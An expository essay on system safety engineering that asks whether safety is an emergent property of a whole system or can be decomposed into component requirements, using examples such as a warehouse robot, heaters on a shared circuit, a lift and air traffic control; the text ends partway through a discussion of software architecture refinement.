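# Is safety a property of the whole system, and can it be broken down into properties of its components?

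## What it means to say that safety belongs to the whole system

System safety is the field of engineering that aims to keep complex systems, such as aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and hospitals, from killing or injuring people or causing other serious loss. Its practitioners commonly hold that safety belongs to a whole system working in its surroundings, and that nobody can find it by inspecting the parts one at a time. This seems to conflict with how they routinely work, which is to turn a safety requirement on an aircraft or a plant into requirements on valves, sensors and programs, and hand those to different suppliers.

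Rushby (1994) reports in *Critical System Properties*, a survey of what engineers demand of computer systems whose failure could be disastrous, that engineers call safety "emergent" because it appears only in the whole system and not in any single component. A mistake in a program may do harm only if a person or a piece of hardware fails at the same moment, so someone who studies the program alone may see no danger in it. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of reusable designs and arguments for safety-critical systems, credits this view to Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT and its best-known advocate. The next sentence gives a second view, which the survey does not treat as a rival to the first: "Given a system decomposition, safety can be rephrased into a composite of component properties."

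### A robot in a warehouse

Gleirscher and Kugele use the example of a mobile robot that carries out tasks in a warehouse. The robot is a system, meaning a set of interacting parts that someone treats as one thing for a stated purpose. Its sensors, brakes and control software are components, each with its own interface and behaviour. People and organisations can be components too, so an analyst studying the whole warehouse would count the shift supervisor as one. An analyst draws a boundary around the system, and the environment is everything outside that boundary that affects the robot or that the robot could harm, such as shelves, stairs and staff.

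An accident (older texts say "mishap") is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or some other defined loss. A hazard is an earlier state of the system that can lead to an accident under some conditions in its environment, such as the robot rolling towards someone who is already too close for it to stop. Whether that person gets hurt depends partly on whether they jump aside, which the designer cannot control. Rushby explains that safety engineers therefore aim to prevent hazards rather than trying to prevent accidents directly.

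Safety is then freedom from accidents, or from unacceptable risk of them. The second part of that definition matters in law. According to Gleirscher and Kugele, regulators in Britain and Australia count a system as safe once any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it is worth. In *Safety-III*, a paper on safety in healthcare, Leveson puts less emphasis on probability and defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable.

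A specification states what a component or system has to do, and a component fails when it does not meet its specification. Gleirscher and Kugele point out that harm can occur without any such failure. Their robot could kill someone with every component in working order if it lacked a function to stop early for moving obstacles.

Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react to an obstacle, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It covers 1 metre while reacting and 1 metre while braking, so a designer thinking of stationary obstacles such as shelves orders a sensor with a range of 2 metres. The sensor, controller and brakes all meet their specifications. Now a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while reading a packing list. The gap closes at 3.6 metres per second once the sensor detects the worker, and only 20 centimetres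 remain when the brakes come on, so the robot hits the worker at almost full speed.

No component failed, but something may still have been at fault. Gleirscher and Kugele say in a footnote that this depends on whether a missing feature counts as a systematic fault, meaning a mistake made in development rather than a part wearing out. They add that such a robot would fall short of the state of the art. Standards bodies treat this kind of case as a separate category. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, ISO 21448 covers unreasonable risk that arises from what a system cannot do, even when nothing in it has failed.

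Calling the omission a fault does not make it a fault in a component, though. The sensor meets its two-metre specification. The mistake was choosing 2 metres, and testing the sensor against its specification would not reveal it, because the right distance depends on the robot's speed, its brakes and how fast people walk.

### Safety is not reliability

Reliability is the extent to which a component or system keeps meeting its specification. Engineers often express it as the probability of doing so over a given period, or as the average time between failures. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) rejects the assumption that accidents will not happen if nothing fails, which she lists among the most pervasive in engineering. A system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse.

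Her example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that dependably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. One could reply that a proper specification would forbid the release, which would make the plant unreliable. Rushby considers a similar reply and allows that it can work, provided that unwritten requirements count, including some that people recognise only in hindsight. But an engineer who wants to measure reliability before an accident needs an existing specification, and in cases like the robot's, the specification itself is wrong.

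For the opposite case, Rushby borrows an example from Leveson's earlier work. A program in a nuclear reactor's protection system checks plant variables against their limits and marks any that are out of range as "tripped". Certain combinations of tripped variables shut the reactor down. The natural way to write the program is to start with every variable untripped and trip each one that exceeds its limit. If the program stalls halfway, the variables it has not reached stay untripped, and the reactor may keep running when it should shut down. The safer version starts with every variable tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. If this version stalls, the reactor may shut down unnecessarily, which Rushby describes as making the plant "unreliable, but not unsafe".

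The second version is better because shutdown is a safe state for a reactor. Its safety therefore depends on the system the component controls, even though the two versions differ only inside that component. Rushby names aircraft flight control as the standard example of a service with no safe alternative, and a flight-control program that responded to every stall by switching itself off would be dangerous.

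Sometimes an engineer has to trade reliability against safety. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a pressurised tank. A stronger tank goes longer between failures, but when it bursts, it does so at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

### The logician's "safety"

Computer scientists also use the word "safety" in a technical sense, which can easily mislead readers of both literatures. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program's behaviour. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Rushby defines a safety property exactly, using traces, which are time-ordered records of the events in one run of a system. A set of traces S is a safety property if every trace outside S has an opening stretch α such that α followed by β is outside S for every continuation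 β. This means that a run that violates the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation.

The bad thing that a formal safety property rules out need not hurt anyone. For example, "the robot's display never shows a negative number of parcels" is a formal safety property. "The robot eventually stops when someone steps in front of it" affects people's safety, but it is not a formal safety property, because a robot that has not stopped yet could still stop later. It would become one if "eventually" were replaced with "within half a second". Rushby warns in a footnote that the technical term has no special connection with the concerns of safety engineers.

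Mixing up the two senses can produce an apparent contradiction. Gleirscher and Kugele write a reliability requirement as "the mean number of steps before the first bad thing is greater than n". If "mean" is changed to "minimum" and n is infinite, this becomes a formal safety property. They conclude that reliability properties are in general weaker than safety properties, while Leveson argues that neither safety nor reliability implies the other. Both are right, because they are comparing different things. Gleirscher and Kugele compare two requirements about the same bad event, one that allows it occasionally and one that never does. Leveson compares two different bad events, departing from a specification and hurting someone.

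The two senses overlap when the bad thing is a hazard. Engineers do prove that systems can never enter a hazardous state, and this is a proof of a formal safety property. But the proof covers only what its author specified. A proof that the robot in the invented example never strikes a shelf would be sound but would not help the worker with the packing list. From here on, "safety" without a qualifier means safety in the engineer's sense.

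### Where the claim came from, and who may approve a component

The idea that safety belongs to the whole system comes from systems theory, which *Engineering a Safer World* dates to the 1930s and 1940s and to figures such as the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Norbert Wiener, who worked on control and communication. They were interested in systems with too many interactions to study part by part and too much structure to study by averages. Leveson applied the idea to software. She recalls in a column in Communications of the ACM that computers hardly ever controlled dangerous machinery directly until about 1980. In papers from 1986 onwards, she argued that engineers should judge programs by the hazards they might contribute to.

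The claim has consequences for anyone who makes or buys components. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, a set of lecture slides, Rushby asks which component makes an airplane safe, and observes that a single component can easily make it unsafe. He connects this with the practice of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and approves other components only as part of one of these. But in a second set of slides, *Beyond Integration*, he argues that an approval process that looks only at the finished system is no longer credible, because manufacturers now subcontract so much and buy so many parts ready-made that the firm assembling an aircraft knows less than it once did about the insides of its subsystems. People who assess artificial intelligence face a similar choice between examining components and examining the whole system. According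 to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies accident research to AI, a model's score on a safety or alignment benchmark describes a component, even when the model is very large and performs most of the system's functions.

### How far apart the two views are

Suppose the robot's designer tries again, this time accounting for people. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop. In that time it travels 2 metres and the worker walks 2.4, so the sensor must detect a person from at least 4.4 metres away. If it does, and the robot reacts within half a second and brakes at the stated rate, the robot will have stopped by the time the worker reaches it. These three component properties form the kind of composite that Gleirscher and Kugele have in mind, and three suppliers could each test their own part on a bench.

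The implication holds only if nobody runs at the robot, the floor is dry, and nobody steps out from behind a shelf 3 metres ahead. None of the three bench tests covers these conditions. Gleirscher and Kugele acknowledge this difficulty and mention contracts, which are specifications that include assumptions about the environment, as a practical way to handle it. They also place hazard analysis at the level of the whole system, and their survey found a lack of research on how to break system safety down into separate local concerns.

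Leveson makes a stronger claim about conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she says that statements about the safety of a valve are meaningless unless one knows what plant the valve is in. *Safety-III* gives the example of someone firing a gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, which is both reliable and safe. In a crowded shopping mall, the gun would be just as reliable, but firing it would not be safe. In her column in Communications of the ACM, she accepts that engineers can usually trace a system's hazards down to the behaviour of its components. But she denies that they can conclude the whole system is safe by showing that each component is safe in isolation.

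So both camps start from the hazards of the whole system and write requirements for its components. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Leveson calls a property emergent if nobody can identify it by looking only at the individual components. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses the word in a weaker sense, for a property that has a short description at the level of the system and a needlessly complicated one at the level of components. If safety is emergent in the weaker sense, the designer's three requirements and their conditions are a long-winded way of stating that the robot does not run people over. If it is emergent in Leveson's sense, any list of requirements on the components alone would leave out some part of that fact, however carefully the designer wrote it.

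## When a property of the whole follows from properties of the parts

Nobody can check whether safety is emergent without first fixing what the word means. Reich (2016), in *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems*, gives a definition exact enough to test, and credits the idea behind it to the computer scientist Arend Rensink. Let α be a property of systems, such as mass, and let α(S) be its value for a system S. An engineer builds a larger system by connecting the parts S₁ to Sₙ in some stated way, which Reich writes as comp(S₁, …, Sₙ). The property α is compositional if there is a function comp_α such that

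α(comp(S₁, …, Sₙ)) = comp_α(α(S₁), …, α(Sₙ)).

The function may use the values of α for the parts and nothing else about them. If no such function exists, α is emergent.

Reich's example of a compositional property is mass, since the mass of the whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. His example of an emergent property is the resonance of an electrical circuit. A resistor, a coil and a capacitor joined in a loop respond most strongly to an alternating voltage at one frequency. None of the three parts has a resonance frequency of its own, so the circuit's resonance frequency can't be calculated from the resonance frequencies of its parts.

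An engineer can calculate a circuit's resonance frequency before building it. The textbook formula is 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitor's capacitance. A coil of 10 millihenries and a capacitor of 1 microfarad give about 1,590 cycles per second. Reich (2018) acknowledges in *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* that the resonance frequency can be expressed as a function of the values of the three parts. Whether the frequency counts as emergent therefore depends on which facts about the parts an engineer may use. It can be calculated from L and C, but not from the parts' own resonance frequencies alone.

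The same thing happens with safety. Suppose two electric heaters share a circuit that can safely carry 15 amperes (A), and each draws between 0 and 10 A depending on its setting. Either heater is safe on the circuit by itself, but at full power the two together draw 20 A, which overloads the wiring and could start a fire. If they are replaced with two smaller heaters that draw at most 7 A each, each heater is again safe by itself, and the pair is safe too, because it draws at most 14 A. In both cases each heater is safe by itself and the circuit is the same, but only the second pair is safe. The safety of the pair is therefore not a function of the safety of each heater, which makes it emergent in Reich's sense. Maximum current is compositional, because the maximum for the pair is the sum of the two maxima. Comparing that sum with the circuit's rating shows whether the pair can overload it.

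### Three questions in one

People who argue about whether safety "reduces" to components may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether safe parts make a safe whole. The second is whether the full behaviour of the parts, together with their connections and surroundings, determines whether the whole is safe. The third is whether engineers can write requirements for each part in advance so that suppliers can work separately and the assembled system will still be safe.

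Much of the writing against component-by-component safety is about whether safe parts make a safe whole. The heaters show that they need not. Leveson observes that two people may each behave safely alone but be unsafe together. In her healthcare example, a hospital laboratory can harm a patient by analyzing a specimen poorly, but she considers it harder to prevent harm from flawed communication between the laboratory and the physician, perhaps through an electronic record system.

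DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, takes the more extreme position in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* that components do not possess the property "safety" at all. Safety would then be like resonance, because the parts would have no values from which to derive the value of the whole. But Leveson points out that a component examined alone can have hazards, such as sharp edges or toxic materials. It seems more accurate to say that some hazards belong to a single component and others arise only between components.

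For the most part, the full behaviour of the parts does determine whether the whole is safe. Reich proves a simple case, in which the whole output of one system becomes the input of the next, by constructing the function that describes the combined system from the functions that describe the two parts. The full behaviour of the whole therefore follows from the full behaviour of its parts, even though its safety does not follow from their safety. Gleirscher and Kugele similarly allow that a system's safety may be "entailed by the compound behavior of its components".

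The parts can determine a property of the whole, however, without anyone being able to calculate it. Reich calls a property "computational emergent" when the function comp_α exists but no algorithm computes it. For example, if a programmer takes a routine that always finishes and repeats it until some condition holds, the routine and the condition determine whether the repetition ever ends, but no general method can work this out for every program. In his 2018 paper, Reich mentions a related difficulty in engineering. Mathematicians can use a Lyapunov function to characterise the stability of a nonlinear system, but they have no general algorithm for finding one.

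The other qualification concerns systems whose members do not control one another. Reich's example is a network of a buyer, a seller, a warehouse, a postal service and a bank. The buyer's order does not determine what the seller will do, so he concludes that no single function describes the network. People around a dangerous machine often do not control one another either. An engineer can still ask whether the system would be safe whatever they did. The heater calculation does this by assuming that users may choose any setting from 0 to 10 A.

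DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay on safety assurance, lists four things that a model must cover: the composition of the system, its environment, the structure of relationships among the parts, and the mechanisms that drive its behaviour. DNV maintains that these are, in principle, necessary and sufficient to explain and predict the behaviour of any engineered system. This is compatible with DNV's claim that components have no safety of their own, because that claim is about whether a component can be called safe, not about what determines the behaviour of the whole. The essay relies on an extended comparison with needles in a haystack and reports no trial of the method. DNV also concedes that an analyst using the framework may still miss dangerous scenarios.

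### What independent limits cost

Even when the properties of the parts fully determine whether the whole is safe, an engineer may not be able to give each supplier a separate requirement without ruling out some safe combinations. The possible settings of the two heaters can be plotted as a square, with one heater's current along the bottom and the other's up the side, each running from 0 to 10 A. Every point in the square is a combination of settings, and the square has an area of 100. The combinations that add up to more than 15 A fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 5 and an area of 12.5. The remaining area of 87.5 is safe.

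Suppose that two suppliers build the heaters without consulting each other. Limiting each heater to 7.5 A guarantees safety, but it permits only a smaller square with an area of 56.25, about 64% of the safe area. No other pair of independent limits that guarantees safety permits a larger area. Both heaters may reach their limits at the same time, so the limits can add up to no more than 15 A, and the product of two such numbers is largest when they are equal. Limits of 10 A and 5 A, for example, permit an area of 50.

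The settings that disappear were all safe. For example, the 7.5 A limit forbids running one heater at 8 A with the other switched off, which uses little more than half of the circuit's capacity. The area measures how many combinations remain, but not how useful they are. The limit would not affect a household that always runs both heaters on medium, but on every cold evening it might restrict one that heats a single room at a time.

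The result holds for any number of components. An independent limit on a component is a set of behaviours it may adopt whatever the others are doing. Together, such limits permit every combination of one allowed behaviour from each component. Mathematicians call this kind of set a product set. Independent limits can therefore match the set of safe combinations exactly only if that set is a product set. Otherwise, limits strict enough to guarantee safety also forbid some safe combinations, unless the components coordinate.

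The safe combinations form a product set if exchanging one component's behaviour between any two of them always gives another safe combination. The heaters fail this test. One heater at 10 A with the other at 5 A is safe, and so is the reverse, but an exchange can put both at 10 A, which is unsafe.

The same heaters pass the test for a different hazard. A child might burn a hand on a hot casing, but not if each casing stays below a certain temperature. Whether one casing is cool enough to touch safely doesn't depend on the temperature of the other, so a limit on each rules out no safe combination of temperatures. The burn hazard therefore decomposes exactly into independent requirements, although the overload hazard from the same heaters does not. An engineer cannot give a single answer, covering every hazard, to whether a system's safety decomposes in this way.

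Independent limits also become more restrictive as components are added. Suppose n heaters share the 15 A circuit and each could draw the full 15 A alone. The best independent limits give each heater 15/n amperes, which allows a fraction n!/nⁿ of the safe combinations. That is 50% for two heaters, 22% for three and about 0.04% for ten. These figures exaggerate the practical loss, because nobody would want most of the excluded combinations, but they explain why engineers of large systems look for something better than a fixed share for each part.

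One alternative is to coordinate the heaters. The second could read the first's current and keep its own within what remains of the 15 A, which would preserve all 87.5 units. But safety would then depend on the message between them. If the first heater jumps from 5 to 10 A while the second is drawing 10 A, the circuit carries 20 A until the message arrives. The first heater must therefore request more current and wait until the second has reduced its own, and the design must specify what happens if no reply comes.

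*Functional requirements decomposition in set-based design* (2022), a paper on designing with ranges of values rather than single values, requires that for every value of certain variables within their ranges, there is a value of another variable that keeps the output of a sub-function within its range. That value can depend on the values of the other variables, whereas a fixed limit of 7.5 A is chosen before anybody knows how much current the other heater is drawing.

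The engineer could also change the system by using a 20 A circuit, which makes the whole 10-by-10 square safe without further limits on the heaters. Under axiomatic design, a theory of engineering design, coupled designs are unacceptable. According to *Complexity and Coupling* (2025), a design is coupled when one choice by the designer affects several of the system's functional requirements. One reason the paper gives for avoiding coupling is that the requirements are then no longer independent, so calculating the probability that the system meets all of them involves their full joint distribution. The rule is sensible advice for someone who can still choose the wiring, but it is less help with a road network, which is meant to be shared.

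### Leveson's argument for emergence

In a 2020 critique of Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who had written that systems of people and technology are "not decomposable", Leveson argues that virtually all systems are decomposable, since engineers make them by putting components together. A property of the system, however, may not be decomposable. The weight of an aircraft is the sum of the weights of its parts, but measuring each car on a road and combining the results won't show whether the road will be gridlocked. Gridlock depends on the number of lanes, the time of day, how many people want to travel, and whether earlier jams have persuaded some of them to leave later or take a train.

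She then lists the conditions under which engineers can analyse components separately and combine the results. Taking the system apart must not distort what they want to study. This requires each component to operate independently and behave the same when examined alone as in the whole system. It also requires that there be no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, and that engineers can examine interactions two at a time. She argues that these assumptions usually fail for today's complex systems, and she calls a property emergent when they fail for it.

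This is a more demanding test than Reich's. The two ordinary heaters nearly meet all of her assumptions, and addition is enough to predict the overload, even though safety counts as emergent under his definition. Putting three of the 7 A heaters on the circuit shows what happens when the assumptions fail. Each heater is safe alone and every pair draws at most 14 A, but all three can draw 21 A, so an engineer who examined them two at a time would miss the danger.

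The assumption that components act the same alone as together can fail. Suppose each heater has electronics that hold its power at 850 watts by drawing more current when the voltage drops. The supply is 120 volts, and the shared wiring has a resistance of 0.5 ohms. Alone, each heater draws 7.3 A and passes a test against the 7.5 A limit. When both run, the extra current in the wiring lowers the voltage at the heaters from about 116 to 112 volts. Each then draws nearly 7.6 A to maintain its power, and the total reaches 15.1 A.

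The arithmetic behind the 7.5 A limit is still correct here, and a heater that never exceeded it would be safe. The mistake was relying on a test of one heater alone, which doesn't show how much current it will draw next to another. A test at 112 volts would have exposed the problem, but the supplier would have needed to know about the wiring and the other heater to choose that voltage. The kind of contract introduced earlier could state the range of voltages, if somebody had worked it out.

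Leveson argues that an emergent property has causes like any other, and that it is explained by interactions among components rather than by the behaviour of each one. For example, she says she can explain why Interstate 5 in Seattle is gridlocked at rush hour every weekday. She also separates systems theory, which she uses for things people design, from complexity theory, which she considers better suited to natural systems such as the weather. Because engineers know the design of an engineered system, she thinks they can usually predict its emergent behaviour, and her method of hazard analysis is meant to help them do so.

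She writes that in forty years she has found almost no accidents that known processes could not explain. The exceptions are a few that nobody investigated properly and some early ones, such as the steam-engine explosions that came before thermodynamics. Her experience is good evidence against the idea that emergent accidents have no explanation. It is weaker evidence that engineers can predict them, because a designer, unlike an investigator, does not know which of countless possible interactions will occur.

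### Rushby's suspicion of the word

In his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby considers failures that nobody predicted from a system's components, interactions or design. He suspects that talk of emergence in such cases is "more glitter than substance". He begins with the idea that a whole may have qualities different in kind from those of its parts, so describing them takes a different vocabulary. For instance, a gas has a temperature, while its atoms have only velocities.

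Philosophers distinguish strong and weak versions of this idea. In the strong version, as Rushby presents it, the whole also affects its parts, as when birds in a flock turn because their neighbours have turned. It is not obvious that anyone could compute the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. Even so, the whole cannot change unless something in the parts changes, so the parts fix the state of the whole even where nobody knows how to derive it. In the weak version, one can compute the behaviour of the whole, but only by simulating the system step by step, because no accurate description of it is simpler than the system itself. The weaker sense in *Unsafe at any AUC* is almost the opposite, because it requires a short description of the whole.

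To Rushby, weak emergence looks like another name for behaviour that current theories do not explain. In a model where every driver keeps to a preferred speed, a traffic jam appears to come from nowhere. If the modeller adds a rule that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake slower ones and must brake, jams follow from the behaviour of the cars. He concludes that qualities are emergent only until somebody learns to explain them. For Reich, resonance remains emergent however well engineers understand it, because the parts still have no resonance frequencies, but on Rushby's account it stopped being emergent when somebody found the formula. *Emergence*, an entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, reports a view close to Rushby's from Abbott, who holds that one can always reduce higher-level entities to physical forces.

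If emergence is relative to what people know, then emergent misbehaviour results from ignorance. Rushby says designers may not know all the requirements they will come to care about. They can verify every property on their list and still see the system fail because it lacks one that nobody wrote down, perhaps because that property makes sense only for the whole system. One of his examples is the synchronisation of routers, the devices that direct traffic through a computer network. If routers that send regular updates start sending them at the same time, the network receives traffic in bursts. An engineer specifying one router at a time would have no reason to mention synchronisation, because it involves more than one router.

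Designers may also not know all of a component's behaviours, especially when they buy a general-purpose product and use only a few of its functions, or they may overlook an interaction. Rushby describes a case where engineers have verified that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. But some behaviour of C disturbs A and B, so P fails when all three are running. For example, a heater and a thermostat might keep a room below 25 degrees, while the heater and a timer keep the heating off at night. If electrical noise from the timer corrupts the thermostat's signal, the room may overheat in the afternoon even though the timer still keeps the heating off at night.

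Rushby is still somewhat hopeful about writing local requirements. He says that researchers in formal methods, who prove things about systems mathematically, already know how to combine local properties into properties of a small system, but can't do this for large systems because too much else is going on. He would like engineers to block unforeseen behaviours and interactions so that local properties can combine "reasonably safely".

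Rushby is critical, though, of a proposal by Black and Koopman. Their *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (2009) looks for special cases in which engineers can partly decompose an emergent safety goal. As Rushby describes it, they want local goals that are together equivalent to the system goal, with an unknown extra element X wherever the local goals fall short. He thinks this rests on an impoverished view of how local goals combine when components interact. The heaters are one example of how X can end up containing most of the system goal. If the local goals are that each heater stays within its 10 A range, then X has to be "the two currents add up to no more than 15 A", which is the original safety goal. Limiting each heater to 7.5 A would guarantee safety without X, but these local goals would not be equivalent to the system goal, because they forbid settings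 that it allows.

Rushby and Leveson agree that people can discover the causes of unforeseen behaviour, but they differ on how much designers know beforehand. Leveson is confident in prediction because she assumes that engineers know the design. Rushby expects emergent misbehaviour to be widespread because people now build systems out of components and other systems that they do not completely understand. Leveson's assumption holds for two heaters with ratings printed on their labels, but it is harder to accept for a plant whose owner has bought control software with hundreds of options and has never seen a full list of what they do.

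## How the boundary and the level of description change what safety means

Even with a full list of what that plant's control software does, somebody would still have to decide where the plant ends before calling it safe. The boundary might take in the operators, the pipeline that supplies the plant's gas, or the town downwind. Gleirscher and Kugele observe that the meaning of a property such as safety depends on the boundary (or perimeter) for which engineers specify it and on the level of description (or abstraction), meaning which details a model of the system keeps. Hazard analysts usually draw the boundary around the whole system, but this leaves much of that choice open because one organisation's whole system is often a component of another's.

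### Who can promise that aircraft will not collide

Rushby considers air traffic control, where the accident to avoid is a mid-air collision. A collision happens only if two aircraft come too close and the pilots then miss the danger or fail to steer out of it. Air traffic control has no control over how alert or skilled the pilots are. It can only try to keep aircraft apart, so he takes its hazard to be two aircraft coming closer than about two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The hazard arises only when both distances are too small at once, since two aircraft at the same height but 100 miles apart are in no danger, and neither are two that cross over the same town with 5,000 feet between them. Controllers therefore have to maintain at least one of the two distances.

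The safety requirement changes with the boundary. A narrow boundary might include only a program that warns controllers about converging aircraft. Its supplier could promise that, if the radar positions are accurate, a warning will appear two minutes before any two aircraft on steady courses lose their separation. The supplier could test this on recorded flights, but the promise would not cover a controller who missed the warning while looking at another screen.

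If the boundary encloses the whole air traffic control service, including its controllers, radar and radios, the requirement becomes keeping aircraft separated. A distracted controller is then a problem inside the system, which the service can address by shortening shifts or adding a second controller. The service still can't guarantee separation unconditionally, because a controller can tell a pilot to stay at 31,000 feet but cannot hold the aircraft there.

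Air traffic control cannot promise that aircraft will never collide, because too much depends on what happens after separation is lost. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute and cover the last two miles in 7.5 seconds. If one is instead overtaking the other at a speed 20 knots faster, closing the same two miles takes six minutes. Rushby reports that safety engineers define the "danger" of a hazard as the probability that it leads to an accident. Air traffic control would count both encounters as the same hazard, but their danger differs greatly.

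In a footnote, Rushby assigns the pilots' alertness and skill to the larger air transport system, of which air traffic control is one part. Regulators and airlines can reduce pilot error with rules on training and testing, and with design standards for displays and controls. An investigator looking into a mid-air collision, such as the one near Washington in 2025, also needs this wider boundary. With it, the requirement can be about collisions, which is what passengers care about. But no single body runs the whole of air transport, so it is harder to say who is promising to meet that requirement. Even if all its members cooperated, they could only make collisions rare.

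### The gun in the desert and the shopping mall

Leveson's gun, which is safe to fire in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall, fits the same pattern. If the boundary encloses only the gun, an engineer can require that it fires when somebody pulls the trigger and at no other time. The manufacturer can test this, and the result holds in both places. This requirement matters because a gun that went off when dropped would endanger shoppers even if its owner never meant to fire it, but it does not cover who is standing nearby.

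If the boundary were widened further to include the mall's management, a ban on guns would be a safety measure inside the system. In her column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson says that such social policies and decisions affect a system's safety even though they usually fall outside its boundary.

She applies the same reasoning to software. The program that tracked the position and motion of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that launcher, she writes, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. In her view, software cannot be unsafe by itself, because it only outputs bits, and physical harm usually requires physical energy. People can still call the program unsafe as shorthand, provided they say which rocket they mean.

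### Writing down the facts outside the boundary

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together on formal methods for software requirements, developed a way to state what a claim about a machine takes for granted. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which is a computer that a project will program, from the environment where somebody will install it. The requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. The environment assertion E is a set of facts that hold there whatever the machine does. The specification S describes what the machine must do at the points where it meets the environment, such as switches and sensors. The developers have to find an S for which

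E, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, without any further knowledge of the environment. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". But what counts as environment depends on the project. Jackson notes that for people writing the kernel of an operating system, the innermost program that manages a computer's hardware, the environment includes the other programs running on the same computer.

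His main example is a lift. The controlling computer can switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor, but it cannot read the car's position directly. It has to rely on two facts about the equipment. A floor's sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it, and when the motor switches off during a climb, the car rises another 8 inches before it halts. The specification is therefore to run the motor upwards until the right sensor comes on, then switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, so the car coasts 8 inches and stops 0.25 inches below it.

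Suppose the brake wears until the car coasts 14 inches. It will stop 5.75 inches above the floor, and passengers may trip as they get out. The program still satisfies S, and R still follows from E and S. But E is no longer true, so the proof doesn't apply to this lift.

Some requirements cannot be met by any specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The sensors and buttons of an ordinary lift cannot identify who pressed which button, so no program connected to them could meet the requirement. Somebody would have to change the environment, perhaps by giving each passenger a card to swipe. Similarly, air traffic control cannot ensure that pilots are alert, because a controller's only contact with a drowsy pilot is by radio.

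False assumptions about the world have contributed to accidents. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* reports that on 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landing at Warsaw in a thunderstorm overran the runway and went over an earth bank, and two people died. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* describes a touchdown so light that the left landing gear leg did not compress enough for the aircraft's computer to register a landing. This delayed the thrust reversers and the spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift, by about 9 seconds. An aircraft travelling at 70 metres per second, a typical landing speed for an airliner of that size, covers 630 metres in that time.

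In Jackson's scheme, R would be that these devices work on the ground and stay locked in the air, where they could cause a crash. The computer used compression of the landing gear to detect that the aircraft was on the ground. R follows only if an aircraft on the runway always compresses its landing gear, and this one did not for those 9 seconds. The landing was also longer because the crew, warned about sudden changes in the wind, had approached faster than usual, as their flight manual instructed.

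Proving that the program met its specification would not have exposed the mistake. Leveson argues in her Communications of the ACM column that formal verification can only show that two formal models are consistent with each other. She adds that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Jackson is less sweeping and attributes the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to relatively straightforward programming errors. Leveson's claim is also hard to refute, because almost any set of requirements looks incomplete after an accident.

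Better evidence comes from faults that engineers recorded before anything went wrong. Rushby cites a study by Lutz of problems found while engineers were assembling and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of 197 faults with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, only 3 were coding errors, and the other 194 were in the specifications of functions and interfaces.

The scheme extends to several components. If S₁ to Sₙ are their specifications, the decomposition is sound when E, S₁, …, Sₙ ⊢ R. For the warehouse robot, the specifications are the sensor's range, the reaction time and the braking rate. The dry floor, the worker's walking pace and the clear view belong to E. This removes much of the disagreement between Leveson and the engineers who decompose safety requirements, because those engineers don't need the component specifications to imply R without E. But the decomposition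 is only as good as E, and writing a good E is especially hard for a car-parts supplier who does not yet know which vehicle will carry the part, or for the developer of an AI model that other companies will build into their products.

### When a lower level does more than the higher one asked

Engineers usually describe a large system at several levels, from a short account of what it does down to program code and circuits, and they may prove that each level implements the one above. Rushby points out that such a proof does not rule out harm, because it shows that the lower level does everything the higher level requires, but not that it does nothing else. In his example, the lower level also copies files to places where they should not go. Similarly, a lift program could take passengers to every floor they requested but sometimes open the doors between floors. Rushby concludes that engineers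 apparently have to verify properties such as security directly in the implementation, and notes that Leveson says the same about safety.

The designer of the lift could add a requirement that the doors never open between floors. This works for any extra behaviour the designer thinks of. Moriconi and Qian (1994), in *Correctness and Composition of Software Architectures*, offer a more general solution for the structure of programs (their components and the connections among them). They assume that a description of this structure is complete. If a connection is neither in the description nor deducible from it, the designer does not intend it, and programmers may not add it. Rushby compares this with the closed-world assumption in artificial intelligence, under which anything not stated to be true counts as false.

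Suppose a designer arranges a program as a pipeline, in which each stage passes data only to the next, so that engineers can easily replace a stage. A programmer who added a loop from stage 3 back to stage 1 would still have data flowing down the pipeline, but replacing a stage would no longer be easy. To exclude such loops, Moriconi and Qian strengthen the usual test. Let Θ be the set of statements that follow from the higher-level description, Θ′ the set that follow from the lower-level one, and I a translation from the higher level's terms into the lower level's. The usual test requires that for every statement F,

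if F ∈ Θ, then I(F) ∈ Θ′.

They also require that

if F ∉ Θ, then I(F) ∉ Θ′.

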